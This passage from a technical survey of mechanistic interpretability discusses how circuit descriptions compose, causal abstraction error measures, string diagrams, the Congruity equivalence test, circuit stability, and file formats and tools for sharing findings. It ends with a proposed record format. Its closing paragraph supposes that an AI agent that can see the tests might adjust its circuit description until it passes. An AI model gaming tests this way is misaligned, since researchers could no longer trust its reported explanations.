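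Match accuracy combines even less well. If three descriptions each match their part of the network on 90% of inputs, the three together are guaranteed to match on only 70%, because their failures may fall on different inputs. They would all match on about 73% if the failures were independent, and on 90% if the failures all fell on the same inputs.

Even 70% holds only if a match means the description passes on exactly the right value. Suppose the first description picks the same token as the network but gives it a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9. This counts as a match, but the second description then receives an input it was never tested on. If this happens on every input, the second description could fail every time.

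Researchers can measure the combined error by replacing many parts at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders for the 32 MLPs of FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. The normalised squared error was 0.001 to 0.011 for the text transcoders and 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders. Small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement, so the evaluation also replaces all 32 MLPs with their transcoders at once and compares complete images on 512 prompts.

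Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways to test stand-ins for a language model's MLPs. An experimenter can replace one MLP at a time, replace them all but give each stand-in the original model's activations, or replace them all and let each stand-in receive the errors of the earlier ones. Perfectly faithful stand-ins would give similar results in all three tests, so differences between the results show how much the errors matter in combination.

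### Stacking levels of description

Descriptions can also form a stack, in which features summarise the weights and a program summarises the features. Ideally, the program's error relative to the weights would be at most the sum of the two steps' errors. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that this bound can fail when error is measured by KL divergence.

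One example is a model of a room with two air conditioners. One simplification removes the effect of the second air conditioner on the temperature, and another then removes the effect of the first. When both air conditioners are set to 100, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for both together, which is more than their sum. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest value 39% of the time, while the final model almost never does. Other examples can make the gap arbitrarily large.

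Rischel and Weichwald propose a different measure, whose value for the whole never exceeds the sum of its values for the steps. In the same example, the values are 0.20 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) contains a similar proof for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. The proof requires that the interventions tested at one level correspond to those tested at the next.

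These results concern several descriptions of one system. Checking a single description link by link raises a different problem, which none of the usual measures solves. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that a description can have zero error for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ and for the effect of $Y$ on $Z$, but still be wrong about the effect of $X$ on $Z$.

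Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips and $Z$ copies $X$. A description with three independent coins passes both the check from $X$ to $Y$ and the check from $Y$ to $Z$, because changing $X$ does nothing to $Y$, and $Z$ comes up heads half the time whatever happens to $Y$. But the description misses that $X$ affects $Z$ without going through $Y$. Such bypasses are common in transformers because the residual stream lets an early head affect the output directly as well as through later heads.

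### String diagrams as a syntax for circuits

In a string diagram, boxes stand for processes and wires for the values that pass between them. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) gives two rules for combining diagrams. Two diagrams can be connected in sequence only if the output wires of the first match the input wires of the second, while any two diagrams can be placed side by side. These rules make string diagrams a formal language as well as a kind of picture, and compiler writers have used them as an intermediate form between high-level languages and their implementations.

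The diagrams also show details that a formula leaves out. For example, the expression $f(g(x), g(x))$ doesn't show whether $g$ runs once and its result is copied, or runs twice. The difference matters when disabling $g$ in a network with backup heads, because a second copy would keep working.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, separate a model's diagram, its syntax, from the functions that the boxes compute, its semantics. If $[\![f]\!]$ is the function that box $f$ computes, then

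$$[\![f \text{ followed by } g]\!] = [\![g]\!] \circ [\![f]\!],$$

so the parts and their wiring determine what the whole diagram computes. A transformer with a fixed input length fits this scheme, but drawing one doesn't explain it. Tull and colleagues point out that its internal components, such as attention heads, usually have no human meaning in advance.

Gauderis and colleagues build on this to define a compositional interpretation. One mapping, $I_S$, gives an explanation to each box in the diagram. Another, $I_C$, gives an explanation to each function, based only on its behaviour. The two must agree:

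$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!] .$$

Suppose a researcher labels a head "previous-token head" because of its place in an induction circuit, but its behaviour shows that it attends to the first token of the text. The two explanations disagree, so the interpretation is invalid. The condition also requires two boxes that compute the same function to have the same explanation, wherever they are in the diagram.

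*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses string diagrams to define a stronger form of causal abstraction. The ordinary definition compares the results of interventions on a whole model. The stronger, component-level version also requires each box in the high-level diagram to correspond to a group of low-level boxes that does the same job. This would suit a library of reusable findings, since each part would have its own match in the network. The paper leaves open how often typical abstractions meet the stronger condition.

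### Measuring an explanation in bits

Many diagrams can describe the same function, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description that is still faithful enough. They split the description length into two costs:

$$L = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}}_{\text{interpretation}} .$$

The representation cost covers the wiring of the diagram $D$ and the function in each box. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate those functions to human concepts. Compressive refinement means rewriting a diagram to lower its representation cost without changing its function.

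Their example is a linear classifier that reads 64 features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box computes all four scores | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour boxes, both reading a shared first step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour box reads only its own 32 features | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

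The last rewrite leaves the function unchanged only if the colour box's output already did not depend on the shared step. In that case, the shorter diagram is also clearer, because it shows that the network handles animals and colours separately.

Replacing the two consecutive linear steps in the third diagram's animal path with a single matrix of 64 weights would shorten the total to 1,136 bits. But if the network does carry out two steps, merging them hides an intermediate value that an experimenter could change. The strict definition of refinement rules out the merge because every original part must keep a counterpart with the same function. A looser definition, under which Gauderis and colleagues place attribution graphs, would allow it because only the diagrams as wholes have to match. Cross-layer transcoders can lose a step of the computation in a similar way.

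The strict version also has a drawback, because a rewrite that must match every part separately cannot reveal a pattern that spans several parts, such as a feature that builds up over many layers.

A refinement shortens the total only if it saves more bits of representation than it adds in interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues don't measure the bits of interpretation, which vary from reader to reader. They propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as the number of bits needed to interpret them, every compressive refinement improves the explanation. This guarantee follows almost directly from the condition, but it is unclear whether anyone can find such a code.

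Their optimism is based on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit knowledge is not too complex. The hope that shorter descriptions will be easier to understand depends on this conjecture, but the formal results don't. The thousands of weak rules that language models use for arithmetic would be a good test. Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments on trained networks, and the classifier is a hand-made example.

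### When two descriptions are the same

Sun and Toneva propose a standard called interpretive equivalence, under which two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It falls between comparing the text of two programs, which is too strict because renaming a variable changes the text, and comparing their answers, which is too loose because a program that sorts a list and one that counts duplicates can give the same answer every time.

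The definition compares sets of networks because a single network can fit several algorithms, as the work on identifiability shows. Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance between the sets to measure how far two descriptions are from equivalent. They find the distance from each network in either set to the nearest network in the other, and take the largest of these distances. The result depends on which alignment maps count as valid, because almost all descriptions become equivalent if the maps are unrestricted.

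Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity. It compares two networks without needing a description of either:

1. Find components in each network that don't affect the behaviour under study, and disable or alter some of them at random. This gives two variants of the first network, $a$ and $a^*$, and two of the second, $b$ and $b^*$, which should still use their original algorithms.
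2. Score one point if the activations of $a$ are at least as close to those of $a^*$ as to those of $b$. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. Score another point if $b$ is at least as close to $b^*$ as to $a$.
4. Repeat for $n$ rounds, add up the points to get $s$, and compute $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be no easier to recognise than a variant of the other, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way and the score is close to 1. If they use different algorithms, each variant is closer to another variant of the same network, and the score is close to 0.

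| $a$ closer to $a^*$ | $b$ closer to $b^*$ | $s/n$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of rounds | 50% of rounds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row shows that the formula can give a perfect score to networks that have little in common. This can happen when the variants of one network are nearly identical and those of the other differ widely, because the two halves of the score can then cancel out. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that wide variation among the implementations of one algorithm can hide a difference between algorithms.

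### Congruity on known and unknown algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew, using their six RASP programs for recognising permutations of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of the programs start by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, and one does so by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

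For each program, they trained 100 transformers to follow it, using the method behind InterpBench. The 600 networks had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all were at least 96% accurate. Networks that followed the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between that group and the other two programs. The procedure clearly separated the two broad approaches, even though the networks differed greatly in size.

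The next experiment tested language models on choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share a different one. With ten variants of each model and 200 sentences, Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B.

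The evidence is weaker than in the first test, however, because models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, either of which could make their activations similar. A more convincing test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one. A few pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

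Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction scored 0.48 against its circuit for naming parts of speech, higher than the average among the sorting programs. The score was even higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as one would expect if predicting these depends mainly on grammar. These differences between groups of tokens are more informative than any single score.

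A high score means that an explanation of one network may also apply to the other, but someone still has to find that explanation.

### Whether circuits are stable enough to combine

Combining circuits makes sense only if a circuit is much the same across examples of a task and differs from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They measured both in five language models on six tasks, including addition, choosing between names and answering science questions.

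For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit of the model affected the answer and took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

| | Components | Neurons |
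|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is disabled instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of components are consistent across examples but not specific to a task, since disabling the circuit for one task harms other tasks about as much as that task. Circuits made of neurons are specific but change almost completely from example to example. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like those made of neurons, rather than combining the strengths of both kinds.

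The 17 components shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B help explain the lack of specificity. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the beginning of the text. A whole MLP block can do different things for different tasks, so a description that only names the block leaves out the information needed to connect it to anything else.

Li and Subramani cite a study of string-editing tasks in which circuits for similar operations overlapped, and researchers could combine those circuits to represent more complex operations. However, overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share an algorithm, because component circuits overlap even for tasks as different as addition and answering science questions.

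The choice of method affected which units were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. When Li and Subramani used two attribution methods on the same task, the component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for two different tasks, found with one of these methods, had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone combining circuits from two papers would first need to know that both papers used the same method and the same kind of unit.

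Part of the inconsistency may come from grouping examples by task. Researchers usually write prompts from a template and assume that the model handles them all the same way. Rai and colleagues instead group prompts by the connections that matter for each one. They compress the record of these connections to 20 numbers per prompt, cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm, and search for a separate circuit for each group.

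The method divided a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences, given to GPT-2 small, into seven groups without being told which task each prompt came from. Every group contained prompts from only one task, and the groups' circuits worked well on their own task and poorly on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

Results within a single task were mixed. Rai and colleagues had found seven pairs of task variants for which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The method largely separated the prompts in all seven pairs, and in four the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two for a random split. For pairs in which at least one circuit did transfer, the method was not consistently better than a random split. The method was given the number of groups in these tests.

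If the groups do reflect different mechanisms, each one gives its circuit a range of valid inputs based on the model's behaviour rather than a researcher's template. But before a contract can use a group's list of prompts as an assumption, someone has to work out what those prompts have in common. Rai and colleagues also leave open how to decide which group a new prompt belongs to.

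## File formats, tools and the contents of a shared notation

Researchers can reuse a contract, an alignment map or a test score only if it is saved with the description it belongs to. Current tools save some of this information, each in its own format. Graph files store nodes and edges, intervention libraries store experiment settings, and the evidence for a label mostly stays in a paper or a researcher's notebook.

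### What a graph file keeps

The circuit-tracer library computes attribution graphs for open-weight models. Its announcement, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), also introduced a viewer on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse and label features. Lindsey and colleagues later counted more than 7,000 graphs generated there, so Neuronpedia's file format is probably the closest the field has to a standard.

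The *circuit-tracer* library stores each graph as a matrix of direct effects. A user then labels features and groups them into supernodes, and the viewer keeps all of this annotation in the page's web address (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). For example, the address of the paper's graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" includes the label "Texas" and six node IDs, such as `20_15589_9`, which stands for layer 20, feature 15589 and position 9.

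The address does not include the evidence for that label. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The library represents each change as four numbers (layer, position, feature and new value), which would be easy to store with the graph.

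Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the full schema for the files the viewer reads. Every file must have a model ID, the prompt and its tokens, and lists of nodes and links. Each node needs a layer, a position, a type and a label, and each link needs a weight. Activations, pruning settings and the version of the generating software are optional. The schema has no fields for interventions, test scores or the range of inputs to which a label applies. The model ID is a short name such as "gemma-2-2b", which does not identify a specific version of the weights. A companion file for each feature holds sample texts grouped by activation strength, so a reader can see what the label summarises but not how it was tested.

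The site also has a validator, but a schema can only catch errors of form. A label can be any text, including an empty string. One field can even have two meanings. If the features come from Neuronpedia's own collection, the `feature` field must combine the layer $\ell$ and the index $f$ into a single number,

$$\frac{(\ell+f)(\ell+f+1)}{2} + f,$$

so feature 3829 in layer 8 becomes 7,367,032. In other files, the same field can hold the plain index.

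*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that also trains the cross-layer transcoders. It builds a database with an entry for every feature, containing the texts that activate the feature most and, optionally, an explanation written by a language model. Keeping the explanation with these texts preserves part of the evidence for it. Texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature would show that the explanation is too broad, but the entries don't include any. CLT-Forge computes its graphs with circuit-tracer, and these still treat attention patterns as fixed.

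### Libraries for running interventions

The libraries pyvene, nnsight and TransformerLens let researchers read and change a model's internal values. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) represents interventions as data instead of code. A configuration specifies a layer, a component and a kind of intervention, and users can share it on a public model hub. It can include the rotation that distributed alignment search learns, so pyvene can already save an alignment map. In the paper's examples, however, the inputs, token positions and expected answers are in the code that runs the experiment. The configuration alone shows where a variable is, but not its name, its possible values or the inputs used to test it.

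The kind of test behind an entry also matters. When Wu and colleagues looked for the gender of a name in Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could read it with 100% accuracy from almost every component, but trained interventions worked in far fewer places. An entry such as "gender, layer 8, 100%" could therefore describe information that the model never uses.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes nnsight, a library that saves the whole experiment. It turns a researcher's code into an intervention graph, a JSON file that others can store, rerun or send to a remote server. Getter edges take values out of the model's computation, and setter edges put changed values back in. A valid graph has no cycles, and a tool can check for them before running it. For example, an experiment cannot use a value from layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run, because that would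 create a cycle.

One experiment in the NNsight paper sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention graph contains this change but not the claim that the neurons invert the meaning of the output. The format has since changed, and documentation for a later version of NNsight describes extracting the user's code and running it in a separate thread.

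TransformerLens names the places in a model where researchers can intervene, and it can store the activations from a run. It has no file format for findings, which exist only in the researcher's own code and text. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes how some of the names have changed. The input to the first layer was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, although the old name still works for now.

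A change to the default weights could cause more trouble. Earlier versions adjusted a model's weights when loading it, for example by subtracting the average from everything a component writes to the residual stream. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the adjustments. The adjustments change the model's internal vectors but not its predictions, so an alignment map fitted under one default can fail under the other. If a record gives only the model's name, a reader can't tell which weights were used.

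### A typed record of circuits

*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a shared record. Its library contains 13 algorithms for finding circuits, which all produce the same kind of file. Each file records the task, the model, the algorithm and its settings, the level of detail, and a score for each component. Tools for pruning, editing or fine-tuning a model can use the file regardless of which algorithm produced it.

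A separate report covers six kinds of check. Two measure faithfulness, one by patching in activations from altered prompts and the other by ablation. The rest measure stability across data samples, robustness to prompt changes, performance compared with circuits of the same size chosen at random or by weight, and transfer to a related task. The faithfulness score divides by the difference between the model's results on normal and altered prompts. If this difference is close to zero, the score is meaningless, so the report marks it as invalid.

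The file ranks components but has no fields for what they compute. An "MLP neuron" in the file is either one dimension of the residual stream or one of the MLP's hidden units, depending on a setting. Neuron 500 of the same layer could therefore refer to different things in two files.

### Lessons from ONNX and MLIR

Facebook and Microsoft introduced ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) in 2017 so that a network trained in one software framework could run in another. An ONNX file contains the weights, a graph of operations and the version number of the operator list it uses. Layer normalisation became a single operator in version 17, and files using earlier versions had to build it from simpler operators. The standard also defines the new operator in terms of simpler ones, so software that does not support it directly can expand it. ONNX could identify the network in a shared record, but it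 cannot express what any part of the network means.

MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation) is a compiler framework that began at Google and is now part of the LLVM project. Developers extend it by defining dialects, each with its own operations and types, and one program can mix several dialects. A compiler might start with "multiply these matrices", turn it into nested loops, then into jumps between blocks of code, and finally into instructions close to machine code. At each stage, lowering rules replace operations with ones from the next dialect down. MLIR checks that every operation is well formed, but it does not prove that a lowering rule preserves the program's meaning.

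A circuit notation that mixed levels of abstraction would let researchers run partial descriptions. For example, a researcher could write the attention heads as program lines and leave an unexplained MLP as a call to the original weights.

Lowering would work differently, though. A compiler creates the lower level from the higher one, so the two agree if the rules are correct. A trained network already exists, so lowering a description only predicts what the network's activations should be. If $s$ is the value of a variable in the description, $\gamma$ is the map that turns it into activations, and $x$ is the activation in the network, then

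$$x = \gamma(s) + r .$$

The remainder $r$ is whatever the description leaves out. A tool can calculate it on any input, and its size shows how well the two levels agree on that input. As with error nodes in an attribution graph, an exact match after adding $r$ back is not evidence that the description is correct.

### Seven fields

The following list, which is not an existing standard, combines the five requirements for a notation with parts of the tools above and of earlier proposals, such as assume–guarantee contracts and the axioms for testing an interpretation step by step.

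| Field | What it contains | Nearest existing form |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer, and any adjustments to the weights | Model IDs |
| Input domain | A rule for valid inputs and a program that generates them | Task descriptions in Seth and colleagues |
| Typed variables | Each variable's possible values, its location and its alignment map | Saved rotations in Wu and colleagues |
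| Operations | Code in a named language with a version number | D-RASP programs, ONNX operators |
| Remainder | The size of what the description leaves out | Error nodes |
| Tests | Procedures, inputs, counts and controls | The report in Seth and colleagues |
| Links | Records of the parts, and graphs of single runs | Lowering between MLIR dialects |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing any weight changes the code. The domain and the tests let readers check faithfulness, and the typed variables let two records connect. The operations determine most of what the notation can express, and the links let readers start with a short summary and look up details as needed.

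### A record for induction

Here is such a record for an imaginary two-layer model without MLPs. All names, hashes and numbers are illustrative.

```
name:      induction
label:     "repeats the token that followed the earlier copy"
language:  d-rasp 1.0

model:
  weights:     sha256 7c1e...
  tokenizer:   sha256 90ab...
  adjustments: none

domain:
  rule:      begins with a start token;
             the last token has exactly one earlier copy
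  length:    3 to 128 tokens
  predicts:  last position only
  generator: one_match.py, sha256 51d0...

variables:
  pos:     Position,   from input
  tok:     Token,      from input
  mark:    Mix[Token], layer 0 head 3 output,
           linear map, 64 dimensions, mark.safetensors
  copied:  Mix[Token], layer 1 head 5 output,
           linear map, 64 dimensions, copied.safetensors

operations:
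  s1     = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=10*(k==q-1))
  mark   = aggregate(s=s1, v=tok)
  s2     = select(q=tok, k=mark, op=10*(k==q))
  copied = aggregate(s=s2, v=tok)
  logits = project(inp=copied, op=8*(inp==out))

contracts:
  mark:    guarantees weight on previous token >= 0.90
  copied:  assumes    weight on previous token >= 0.80

remainder (share of variance):
  mark:    0.11   # head also attends two tokens back
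  copied:  0.16
  logits:  0.21   # other heads and the direct path

tests (tests.py, sha256 e40b..., seed 7):
  same output:              1880 of 2000, lengths 3 to 128
  both maps substituted:    1760 of 2000, lengths 3 to 128
  marks swapped:             870 of 1000, lengths 5 to 64
    tokens unseen in fitting: 850 of 1000
    random-weight network:     30 of 1000
  # swap tests use only pairs where the answer should change

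links:
  part:    previous_token_head, version 3
  trace:   k_r_m_k.json (attribution graph)
```

The type `Mix[Token]` is a set of token weights that sum to one. It lets a mark be 94% the previous token and 6% the one before that, which a plain `Token` could not express. The factors of 10 set how sharply each head concentrates its attention, and the factor of 8 sets how much the copied token's logit rises.

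The contract follows from this arithmetic. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, the matching mark has a weight of only 0.80, and no other mark contains the same token. The matching position then scores 8 and the others score 0, so the matching position gets $e^8/(e^8+127)$, or about 96%, of the attention. A tool could not calculate this share without a number for sharpness.

### Checks a tool could run

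| Check | Method | Result for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hash the loaded weights and tokenizer | Continues only if both hashes match |
| Types | Confirm that every `select` compares values of compatible types | Passes, but `k=pos` in `s2` would fail |
| Order | Confirm that each operation reads only values that already exist | Passes, since layer 1 reads from layer 0 |
| Contract | Compare the guarantee with the assumption | Passes, since 0.90 is more than 0.80 |
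| Example | Run the program on "k r m k", then swap the marks on "r" and "m" | Predicts "r", then "m" |
| Scores | Rerun the test script with the same seed | Should reproduce the counts |
| Coverage | Compare the tested lengths with the domain | Warns that swaps cover only up to 64 of 128 tokens |
| Missing tests | Look for a swap test for every mapped variable | Warns that `copied` has none |

The first five checks take little computing time and could run whenever someone edits the record. They would catch many mistakes that are easy to miss in a prose account, such as a variable that one step writes as a position and another reads as a token. They cannot show that the description is true of the network. For that, the tool has to rerun the tests, and someone has to judge whether the tests were hard enough. The low score on a random-weight network is one sign that the tests were hard enough.

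A tool could not determine from this record whether the domain is interesting. A description that holds when a token has exactly one earlier copy may cover little of ordinary text. Readers can at least see that restriction in the record, which they could not do from a label such as "induction head".

### Objections to standardising now

A standard written today might specify units that researchers will soon abandon. TransformerLens had a similar problem because its earlier versions translated every model into one common implementation so that the same analysis code would work on all of them. Larson reports that adding each architecture took so much work that support lagged behind the field. Version 3.0 instead wraps each model's original code in an adapter and supports 48 architectures.

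The units in attribution graphs are changing too. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a new type of node for attention on Neuronpedia, along with lists of the feature pairs that make one position attend to another. A weight-sparse model in which negative activations carry meaning also needed a new display. A format that allowed only transcoder features with positive activations could not have represented the attention nodes or the negative activations.

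These examples are a good reason not to freeze the operations yet, but they matter little for the other fields. Weight hashes, input ranges and test scripts are useful whether the nodes are heads, features or pieces of weight matrices. Researchers could standardise those fields now and give each language of operations its own version number, as ONNX and MLIR do. However, two valid records may then use different languages, and nobody could compare their operations until someone wrote a translation. MLIR has the same limitation, because its shared framework does not supply a conversion between every pair of dialects.

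A standard could also require the wrong score. Seth and colleagues point out that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding algorithms, so requiring one method would make every comparison depend on an arbitrary choice. Saving the test script is safer because others can rerun it with a different ablation.

Labels in ordinary language are harder to standardise. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that an automatic method had labelled "citation numbers". The token after its strongest activations was always "8", so "say 8" was a better label, but any check of the file's format would accept both.

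One remedy is to attach a small program to the label. Lin and colleagues describe an attempt by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim to explain single weights by finding a text pattern or Python function that correctly predicts when a weight matters. Such a function could test the label "say 8" on new text. It would work less well for a feature that represents the names of aunts and uncles, because no short pattern picks these out. A language model could classify those cases, but the record would then also have to identify the model and its prompt, and the model's mistakes would become part of the label's definition. Some labels will probably have to remain comments for human readers, and tools should treat them as comments.

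AI systems may also need a different format from people, because a length limit chosen for human readers would remove detail that an agent could use. For example, an agent could work through the 3,200 weak rules that a language model uses for one arithmetic operation, which few people would read. AI systems already write many feature labels, and researchers have begun to test agents that explain whole circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a 2026 paper, uses circuits whose correct explanations are derived from RASP programs, because an agent may have memorised the published explanations of famous circuits.

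Compilers handle a similar difference by storing programs in a compact binary form for machines and an equivalent text form for people. A readable summary of 3,200 rules could not be equivalent to the full list, so it would need its own record, with its own remainder and test scores, and a link to the full list's record.

Automation also makes independent tests more important. An agent that can see the tests could adjust its description until the description passes, much as a flexible alignment map can fit an untrained network. Someone else would have to choose some of the test inputs and interventions after the agent submits its record.
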